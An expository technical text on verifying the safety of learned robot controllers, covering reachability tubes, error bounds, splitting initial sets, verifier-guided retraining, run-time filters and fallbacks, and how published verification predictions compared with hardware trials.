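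A controller that violates a constraint in the model may not violate it on the machine. Engineers can judge how likely a real violation is by finding the smallest error bound that allows one. In the corridor, this bound is about 0.0148 for a start at 0.5, but only 0.0018 for a start at 0.6. If no held-out error exceeds 0.005, a violation from 0.5 would require errors about three times as large as any on record, all in the same direction, while a violation from 0.6 would require only errors of ordinary size. Engineers can then test the start at 0.6 by running the robot in an open hall, with tape in place of the walls. If the robot crosses the tape, the controller violates the constraint on hardware too.

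### Locating the source of the width

Simulating the controller from single starts without errors shows whether it fails in the model itself. A tube from a single start with the full error set shows how much width the errors add, and a tube from the whole initial set with zero error shows how much the set calculation adds. In the corridor, the simulations and the zero-error tube stay short of the wall, but the tube from a single start at 0.6 with errors reaches it, so the error set causes the check to fail.

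A proof of safety can fail both because the controller has a real fault and because the calculated bounds are loose. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, tried to verify six existing safe-learning methods on a simulated quadrotor among moving obstacles. For five of the methods, they could not prove any part of the initial set safe for 50 steps, although more than 99% of sampled starts were safe. Most of the failed proofs therefore came from loose bounds. But a few sampled starts led to violations, so tighter bounds could not have proved the whole initial set safe.

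### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set into pieces and checking each one helps when the tube from the whole set touches the unsafe set but the tubes from single starting states stay clear of it. *OVERT* (2021) explains that a large initial set forces the tool to approximate the dynamics over a larger region and can span many on-off patterns of the network's units. The pieces are independent, so a computer can check them in parallel.

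Splitting the initial set can add very little run time. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou present DiffReach, which runs on a graphics card. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of a tube from 91.94 to 27.56 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a method with 16 pieces gave bounds twice as tight as an earlier method's and ran ten times faster, although the two methods also differed in how they bounded the network.

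The gain depends on which coordinates are cut. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) cuts those that most influence the safety property. Wu and colleagues first cut the coordinates that appear in the constraints, such as a drone's position and angle.

Varying the size of the pieces can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a tool bounds the corridor's steering and motion separately, which multiplies the width of the interval by 1.45 per step even when the model is exact. Proving all the starts safe then takes 523 equal pieces, but only 48 if the pieces are narrow near 0.6 and wider towards the centre.

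*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) notes that splitting works best when the initial set is large but has few dimensions. Marzari and colleagues say that the number of verification calls grows exponentially in the worst case. For a robot arm with 40 state coordinates, Shen and Chou needed 512 pieces to narrow the hand's computed horizontal range from 0.84 to 0.74. The range in 100,000 sampled runs was 0.48.

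Splitting also can't remove width that comes from the error set. If the tube from a single start already touches the unsafe set, as it does from 0.5 in the corridor, splitting into smaller pieces won't prove that start safe.

### A tighter calculation or a shorter horizon

If the tube for even a small piece of the starting set is much wider than the spread of simulated runs with errors at their limits, the set representation is probably too loose. In the corridor example above, bounding the steering and the motion as one expression proves all the starts safe without splitting. Shen and Chou found that interval bounds on a quadrotor often overflowed to infinite volume, and the tubes remained very loose even with 64 pieces. DiffReach's Taylor models gave much tighter tubes in a similar time.

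A tighter method usually takes more computation. Engineers also have to check that it is still sound, because a box around sampled runs will look tighter than any sound tube but may miss a run that violates the constraints.

When the tube touches the unsafe set only near the end of the horizon, engineers can certify fewer steps. Long horizons are hard even for recent tools. For a neural quadrotor controller, the median volume of DiffReach's tubes was 1.9 times that of densely sampled runs at the original horizon, and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. These medians exclude tubes of infinite volume, which made up 42% of the total. Splitting the three orientation angles reduced the longer horizon's ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite tubes to 24%.

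A shorter horizon weakens the safety claim. The corridor tube is clear for six steps, but by then the robot may be at 0.94, where one more allowed error takes it into the wall. The six-step result is useful only if the robot stops, or a safe controller takes over, by the end of the sixth step. Engineers should always state the horizon with the verdict so that readers don't assume the result holds beyond it.

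### Collecting more transitions

More data can help when the violating run depends on errors larger than any on record, or when the tube enters a region with no measurements. The most useful transitions lie along the controller's path, where the tube is widest. Suppose new measurements reduce the corridor's error bound to 0.001 at offsets below 0.8 but leave it at 0.02 beyond that. The worst run from 0.6 still hits the wall on the ninth step. With a bound of 0.001 everywhere, it ends at 0.990. The data still needed are therefore close to the wall, where collecting them is most dangerous.

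If the wall doesn't affect the robot's motion, engineers can collect these transitions in the open hall. A drone near a wall flies in disturbed air, however, so the measurements have to come from there. One cautious approach is to work towards the wall in small stages:

- Use the current error bound, with an allowance for how quickly the error can change, to find states from which a single step cannot cause a collision. With errors of up to 0.02, these are the offsets below 0.933.
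- Record one step, stop the robot, and update the bound before moving closer.

This only works if the robot can stop in time. Tethers and soft barriers reduce the damage from a mistake. Driving slowly is also safer, but errors may be smaller at low speed than at the controller's normal speed.

New data may also reveal larger errors. Engineers then have to enlarge the error set, which widens the tube, even if this makes the check fail. If the controller is a planner that uses the learned model, refitting the model also changes the controller, so the whole check has to be repeated.

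### Restricting the starting states

If the failing initial states are clustered together and the task doesn't require starting from them, operators can keep the controller and start it only from the safe subset outside the backward reachable tube. They must then be able to measure the system's actual state and keep it within that subset until the controller takes over.

Suppose the corridor robot's position sensor can be wrong by 0.01, and the robot can drift by 0.025 between the reading and the takeover. The start-up software should then accept only readings below 0.424, instead of the computed limit of 0.459. The limits on every other state coordinate need the same kind of margin. A mark on the floor helps an operator place the robot but does not control its speed or heading. If the safe subset has several parts, engineers have to shrink each one by the measurement error, and a narrow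 part may disappear.

An automatic interlock is more reliable than an instruction to operators. It should compare all the measured coordinates with the safe subset just before the controller takes over, and block the start if any reading is missing. It should repeat the check after every interruption, because a robot that someone has pushed aside or stopped mid-task restarts from a new state. If a drone switches controllers in flight, a simpler controller has to hold it inside the safe subset until the switch.

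### Retraining with the verifier in the loop

Retraining is appropriate when the controller fails in the model even with little or no model error, and the task requires the starting states from which it fails. Ordinary retraining may produce another controller that nobody can verify, so some methods include the computed bounds in the training loss.

Wu and colleagues start from a controller trained with an existing safe-learning method and extend its verified horizon one step at a time. At step k, the verifier computes a box of reachable states for each piece of the initial set. The pieces whose boxes touch the unsafe set go back into training, with a penalty for the overlap. For an obstacle between a and b, and a box from l to u, the penalty is

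max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

If the obstacle runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the box from 0.3 to 0.45, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. It falls to zero once the box no longer overlaps the obstacle. A buffer stores the pieces that came close to a violation at earlier steps, so training for later steps does not undo the earlier proofs.

If some pieces still fail, the algorithm groups them by the constraint they violate and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. When the machine starts, the measured state determines which controller runs. Near a boundary between groups, a small measurement error could select a controller that nobody has verified for the true state, so engineers should also verify each controller on states slightly outside its group.

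Wu and colleagues compared the results with those of the six existing methods. Each baseline column gives the best value that any of these methods achieved, so the two baseline values in the same row may come from different methods.

| Problem | Steps verified | Best baseline | Reward | Best baseline reward | Starts verified with one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 | 100% |
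| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 | 99.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 | 97.6% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 | 96.9% |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 | 74.7% |

Reward fell by 44% in lane following and 16% for the three-dimensional quadrotor, but by at most 3% in the other problems. In lane following, restricting the starting states might have been better. The baseline with a reward of 383 passed the 80-step check on 99.8% of the initial set, so excluding the remaining 0.2% would have kept the higher reward.

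The quadrotors take 50 steps per second, so the proofs cover one second for the planar quadrotor and 0.3 seconds for the three-dimensional one. Simulations from 10 million sampled starting states found no violations over 500 steps, but they don't prove that none exist. The largest learned model has only two layers of 16 units. Wu and colleagues also treat the learned model as exact, and accounting for a realistic set of model errors would probably shorten the verified horizons.

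DiffReach (2026) makes the bounds part of training differently, by adding a penalty that grows with the tube's width. It can train both the controller and the learned model. The training horizon increases gradually while the allowed uncertainty in the starting state shrinks to its target value. Shen and Chou report much tighter tubes with only slight losses in prediction and tracking accuracy, but they give neither a reward figure nor a longest certified horizon. In a separate test of scale, they computed a tube over 100 steps, or two seconds, for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state coordinates in total. Along the position coordinates, the tube was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled runs.

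Training the learned model to produce narrow tubes is risky because the penalty favours a model in which nearby states stay close together, even if they don't on the real machine. A narrower tube is an improvement only if the modelling error has not grown enough to offset it. Even if the model stays the same, a retrained controller visits different states, so engineers have to measure the error again, repeat the comparison with the data and recompute the tube.

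### Adding a filter or a fallback controller

Retraining may not prevent violations caused by rare events, such as a gust or a motor fault. In those cases, a run-time filter can change or reject dangerous actions, or a fallback controller can take over. Marzari and colleagues describe filters that use a control barrier function, a function of the state that the filter keeps on the safe side of a limit. These filters give strong guarantees when engineers can derive the function from known equations. If engineers have to learn it from data, they must also verify it. Shields, another kind of filter, have mostly worked in small problems with finitely many states.

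A fallback needs enough time to act. Suppose the corridor robot has a second controller that shrinks the offset by 10% per step. With errors of up to 0.02, this controller keeps the robot off the wall from any offset below 1. The original controller can safely take one more step from offsets below 0.933, so the robot has to switch by that offset. If the switch takes effect one step late, the limit falls to 0.869. If the sensor also has an error of 0.01, the robot has to switch at a reading of 0.859.

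A wrong error bound can make this limit too high. Engineers should also test the fallback under the fault it is meant to handle, because a failed motor may disable both controllers. They then have to check the combined system as a new closed loop.

### Choosing the next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation without errors enters the unsafe set | The controller fails in the model | Restrict the starts if the task allows it; otherwise retrain |
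| The replay confirms a violation with errors like those on record | Real danger is likely | Restrict the starts, retrain or add a fallback |
| The replay confirms a violation, but only with errors far larger than any on record | The error set may be too wide | Collect transitions along the run and measure the error again |
| Tubes from single starts are clear, but the tube from the whole initial set is not | The initial set is too large for the calculation | Split it and check each piece |
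| The tube is far wider than runs with errors at their limits | The set representation is loose | Use a tighter representation |
| The tube touches the unsafe set only in the last steps | Width builds up over the horizon | Certify fewer steps and arrange a stop or a fallback before they end |
| The tube enters a region without data | The error there is unknown | Collect transitions in safe conditions |
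| Only a rare fault or disturbance causes the violation | The controller can't handle that event | Add a filter or fallback and check the combined system |
| The search finds no violation and tighter calculations still fail | Unknown | Keep the result as undecided and do not deploy from those starts |

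## How predictions have compared with hardware

The corridor check clears starts below 0.459 and leaves those between 0.459 and 0.6 undecided. Engineers can assess the check by running the robot from both groups of starts in the open hall. Most published hardware trials, however, run only controllers that have already passed a check, so they can reveal where a check wrongly predicted safety but not where it was too cautious.

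### What a fair test needs

Before the first trial, engineers should write down the prediction for every starting state, along with the controller, the error set, the horizon and what counts as a violation. If they can adjust the error set afterwards, they can always find one that would have predicted the violations they saw.

Researchers then run the machine from starting states drawn at random from the region the check cleared and from the flagged region, which it failed to clear. They count a violation from a cleared state as a false-safe result, and a flagged state from which the machine keeps to its constraints as a false-unsafe result.

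Suppose 30 runs from cleared starts produce no violations and 30 runs from flagged starts produce 12. If the verdicts were unrelated to the outcomes, the probability that all 12 violations would fall in the flagged group would be about 1 in 16,000. Sixty runs are therefore enough to show that the check separates dangerous starts from safer ones, but not that the cleared starts are very safe, because 30 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 9.5%. Using all 60 runs on cleared starts, with no violations, would lower that limit to 4.9% but would not show whether the flagged starts were any worse.

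Smaller tests provide even weaker evidence. The simulated robot that hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs would complete ten trials without a collision about 64% of the time.

One violation from a starting state that was predicted to be safe is enough to show that the prediction was wrong. If engineers record the modelling errors during that run, they can find the cause. If any error fell outside the error set, the set was too small. If every error was inside it, the mistake is in the calculation or the software.

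A clean run from a flagged start is much weaker evidence against the check. From 0.5 in the corridor, hundreds of clean runs would not be surprising, because a collision requires a long series of errors towards the wall. The false-unsafe count therefore measures how cautious the check is, and engineers need several runs from each flagged start to estimate it.

None of the next four hardware studies used a controller trained by model-based reinforcement learning. Gupta and Hwang checked such controllers, but on simulated machines. A check that has worked well on other controllers could do worse on these, because they may have learned to exploit errors in the model that the check relies on.

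### From a measured gap to clean runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) based a prediction on measured error and tested it on hardware. They used a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory where researchers run experiments remotely. They modelled both types of robot as a unicycle that drives forwards or backwards and turns.

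The gap between model and machine was measured by sending the robot to a random position, giving it a random command and comparing its next state with the model's prediction. The largest difference in the sample became the error bound. For the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198. By the same formula as for sampled runs, there is 95% confidence that the probability of a new sample exceeding this bound is at most 0.5%. A larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with this. The quadruped test used only 100 samples, which raises the limit on that probability to 3%.

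They then added a random error of up to this size to the model at every step and simulated controllers in random layouts of obstacles and goals. The Robotarium layouts also included three other moving robots. For each machine, they went through at least ten sets of controllers before choosing one that succeeded with a probability of at least 99%, at 95% confidence.

On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in every run, at least 40 on the Robotarium and at least 10 on the quadruped. At 95% confidence, 40 runs without a failure imply a failure rate of at most 7.2%, and 10 imply at most 26%. These results are consistent with the predicted failure rate of at most 1%, but confirming that figure on either platform would take 299 runs without a failure at the same confidence level.

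The size of the error bound also makes the clean runs less surprising. In one Robotarium step of 0.033 seconds, the model robot can move at most 0.0066 m and turn at most 0.10 radians. The bound of 0.198 is nearly twice the largest state change the model allows in a step, so the simulated robots were probably much more erratic than the real ones. However, the simulated errors were random and independent from step to step, so the simulation did not test a steady push in one direction.

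The controllers were hand-designed, and Akella and colleagues tested on hardware only those that had passed the verification step. Testing on the same hardware a few other controllers from their search that had poor simulated results would have shown whether that step distinguished good controllers from bad ones.

A related paper by the same researchers, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), predicts a safety margin instead of a pass-or-fail result. The method finds the test condition with the lowest expected margin in simulation, then subtracts the largest expected difference between simulator and robot. If the lowest simulated margin were 0.30 m and the difference 0.12 m, the real robot's expected margin would be at least 0.18 m in every test condition. Single runs can fall below the expected margin. The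 measured difference also depended on the environment in which the quadruped walked.

### Verified and undecided controllers on a racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, come closer to a fair test because they ran both controllers that had passed verification and controllers that had not. The controllers steered a small racing car through hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many rays. They trained twelve neural networks to steer from 21 of these rays. They trained the networks on hand-written equations for the car and its sensor, using two model-free algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3.

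The verification tool Verisig was used to try to prove that each of twelve networks would keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a 20 cm range. It succeeded for seven networks. The other five were undecided because four runs ran out of time and one crashed the tool. None of the twelve had a predicted violation.

They then drove the car ten times with each network in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table groups their results by training algorithm and verdict.

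| Algorithm | Verdict | Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | Undecided | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | Undecided | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With reflective surfaces covered, verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs. These crashes were false-safe results in a hallway built to match the model. The true number of false-safe results may be higher, because the networks were verified to keep a distance of 0.3 m but the trials recorded only collisions. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. The figures don't support the claim that the verdict itself predicted safety, because undecided networks were safe in 90% of runs, compared with 91% for verified networks.

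In the unmodified hallway, verified networks crashed in 23 of 70 runs. They were safe in 67% of runs, compared with 58% for the undecided networks, but the difference comes from the training algorithm. Five of the six TD3 networks were verified, and TD3 networks rarely crashed. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones did worse than the undecided ones. With so few networks, that reversal may be due to chance, but the verification result clearly added little predictive information beyond which algorithm had trained the network.

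The crashes happened because LiDAR rays reflected off shiny surfaces, and the sensor then reported that nothing was there. The verified model did not include this fault, so its guarantee did not cover cases where the sensor data showed an opening in place of a wall. An error set for the car's motion would not have helped, because the fault was in the sensor.

Ivanov and colleagues later added the fault to their simulator by dropping five rays at random near the turn. Four networks then stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same four had stayed safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The simulator with the fault ranked the networks much better than the proof had. However, the researchers chose the fault pattern after seeing the crashes, so a fair test would need new networks or another hallway.

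### Whether a larger verified region predicts success

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) proposes judging a controller's readiness for hardware by the size of the region from which it passes verification.

They studied a cart-pole, in which a cart balances an upright pole, and a quadrotor with twelve state coordinates. For each machine, they began with a linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states from which that controller provably satisfies the constraints, provided the machine follows a linear model. They then trained a neural network in simulation and enlarged the ellipsoid in stages:

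1. Lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid.
2. Adapt the network to the larger region with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well.
3. Simulate runs from random starts in the region. Accept the region if there are enough runs without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs fail. This takes at least 459 runs.
4. If some runs fail, add them to the training set and try again. If no network passes, return to the last accepted region and stop lengthening that axis.

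The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the original ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. The average axis became about 1.57 times as long in both cases, and the quadrotor's volume grew more because its state has more coordinates. The proof for the original ellipsoid covers every start inside it for all time, but only for the linear model. The guarantee for the final regions comes from sampled runs in a nonlinear simulator, covers a fixed horizon and allows up to 1% of runs to fail.

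On hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two neural networks, one of them trained with noise in its observations and actions. They started the cart 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28 m from its target, with and without a large fan blowing at it, and with a position limit of 0.35 m. The network trained with noise settled fastest in all six conditions. From 0.28 m without the fan, it took 85 steps, while the linear controller took 967. The other network was less consistent. From 0.28 m with the fan on, it took the full 1,000 steps, while the linear controller settled in 118.

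The real quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. Both networks completed the course with and without wind from a fan, but the linear controller failed when the fan was on. The proof for that controller assumed a linear model without wind, so it did not cover this test. The published tables and descriptions give times and tracking errors but not the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

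To test whether region size predicts success, Curcio and colleagues compared networks from the first stage of training with networks from the last. On the cart-pole, the first-stage network trained without noise failed to balance the pole, while the one trained with noise succeeded but was less stable than its final version. The quadrotor networks were compared only in the Gazebo simulator, where both first-stage networks failed. In each case the network with the larger region did better, but it had also trained for longer and on harder starts, either of which could explain the result. A better test would compare several controllers with equal training but different region sizes.

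Four controllers trained by model-free reinforcement learning failed the simulated check, with violation rates in the enlarged regions of 7% to 20% for the cart-pole and 15% to 54% for the quadrotor. Hardware trials could have tested these predictions, but Curcio and colleagues deployed only controllers that had passed.

### Violation rates on a humanoid

A robot can break a constraint many times without falling, so counting violations gives much more information than recording one outcome per run. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted them on a Unitree H1 humanoid and in a simulation of it. They had trained the walking controller with PPO, a model-free algorithm, and a method that randomly ends training episodes when the robot breaks a constraint.

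Without a filter, the controller broke constraints 10.04 times per second on the robot and 3.14 times per second in simulation. Both totals cover the same four types of constraint, but the mixture differs:

| Constraint | Simulation, no filter | Robot, no filter | Robot, torque version of filter | Robot, acceleration version of filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
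| Distance between body parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total per second | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

All the simulated violations were torque violations, so the simulation predicted no joint-velocity violations, but the robot produced about one per second. The ratio of the totals, roughly three to one, does not show this difference. The rates come from short runs on one robot, so they show that the simulation was wrong about this robot but not how the error varies between robots or floors.

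At each step, the run-time filter takes the torques the controller requests and searches for joint accelerations that satisfy all the constraints. One version stays as close as possible to the requested torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce. Both versions removed every torque violation, but neither removed the velocity violations. The acceleration version had slightly more velocity violations than the unfiltered controller.

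In simulation, both versions of the filter reduced all violations to zero, so the simulation was also too optimistic about the filtered robot. The filter's own theory explains why. To keep a joint's velocity v below its limit v₊, it requires

acceleration ≤ λ(v₊ − v),

where λ sets how sharply the joint must slow down near the limit. If the real acceleration can differ from the planned one by up to δ, a joint that starts within its limit can exceed it by as much as δ/λ. With λ = 20 per second and δ = 4 rad/s², that is 0.2 rad/s. In the simulation δ was close to zero. On the robot, the manufacturer's model had the mass wrong by more than 8 kg, and the researchers could correct this only partly. They also suspect that their estimate of outside forces lagged behind when a foot hit the ground.

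Muraccioli and colleagues deliberately provoked one violation on hardware. They started a Kinova robot arm from a configuration that its controller had not trained on, and the unfiltered controller drove a joint past its limit until the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits from the same start. No prior check had flagged that start, but the demonstration shows that engineers can sometimes run a dangerous start safely if the machine has reliable built-in protection. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the most aggressive humanoid tests only in simulation because of the risk to the hardware.

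### Predictions from learned video models

A learned video model predicts the camera images that will follow from a robot's actions. To evaluate a policy, engineers supply a first image, let the policy choose an action, generate the next image with the video model, and repeat. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. This method counts outcomes in sampled runs, using a learned model instead of a simulator and no error set. The policies are usually large generalist networks that follow instructions and learn mostly from recorded demonstrations. The video model is used only to test them.

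Several recent studies report close agreement with real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between scores in its video model and real-world scores. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. In that last evaluation, the video model received each session's first image and the policy's sequence of actions. If those actions were recorded in the real session, they already reflected what the robot saw as it moved, and they would not be available before a first run.

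A high correlation does not mean that the predicted failure rates are right. Suppose four policies fail in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of real trials, and a video model predicts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The correlation is perfect, but each predicted rate is half the real one. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and recommends using the predictions to rank policies. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) also reports that its model preserved the ranking of policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. A ranking helps a team choose between policies, but it doesn't show whether the best one is safe enough to run.

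Predictions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *ProWorld* warns that a video model may show an interaction succeeding when it would fail on the real robot, such as a grasp that would slip. Its developers added simulated failures to the training data to reduce this error. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared eight policies for a two-armed robot in 80 matched scenes. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but the predicted ranking of the policies was accurate.

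The same team also tested predicted violations, which the studies of the racing car, the cart-pole and the quadrotor did not. They edited images to add hazards, such as a sharp object near something it could damage, and let a policy act in the video model. When the generated video showed unsafe behaviour, they rebuilt some of the scenes with real objects and reproduced the behaviour on the robot. These examples show that a video model can predict real hazards before anyone builds the scene. The team would have to test a random sample of the predicted violations on the robot to estimate how often the warnings are false, and a random sample of the scenes predicted to be safe to estimate how many hazards the model misses.

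Task success is also different from satisfying a constraint. For a check before deployment, it matters more whether the model correctly predicts which conditions turn a safe run into a failure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this for task failures in *WorldFailBench*. They treated a conventional simulator as the real system and looked for pairs of similar scenes, differing for example by a few centimetres in an object's position, where a policy's success rate was at least 30 percentage points lower in one scene than in the other. They then ran the same policy in seven video models.

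In 400 of 420 comparisons, the video model understated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced the policy's success rate from 100% to zero, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 59% to 76% of cases, while repeating the runs in the original simulator identified it in at least 95%.

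The way Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs explains part of the understatement, because when the true change is large, random predictions will usually be smaller. It doesn't explain the errors about which scene is harder, which are more serious when choosing safe starting states.

Among these models, the one whose success rates best matched the simulator's, with a correlation of 0.597, was still poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy failed, with a correlation of only 0.052. Zhang and colleagues also collected 400 runs on a real G1 humanoid to compare the types and stages of failure, but they tested the boundaries between success and failure only in simulation.
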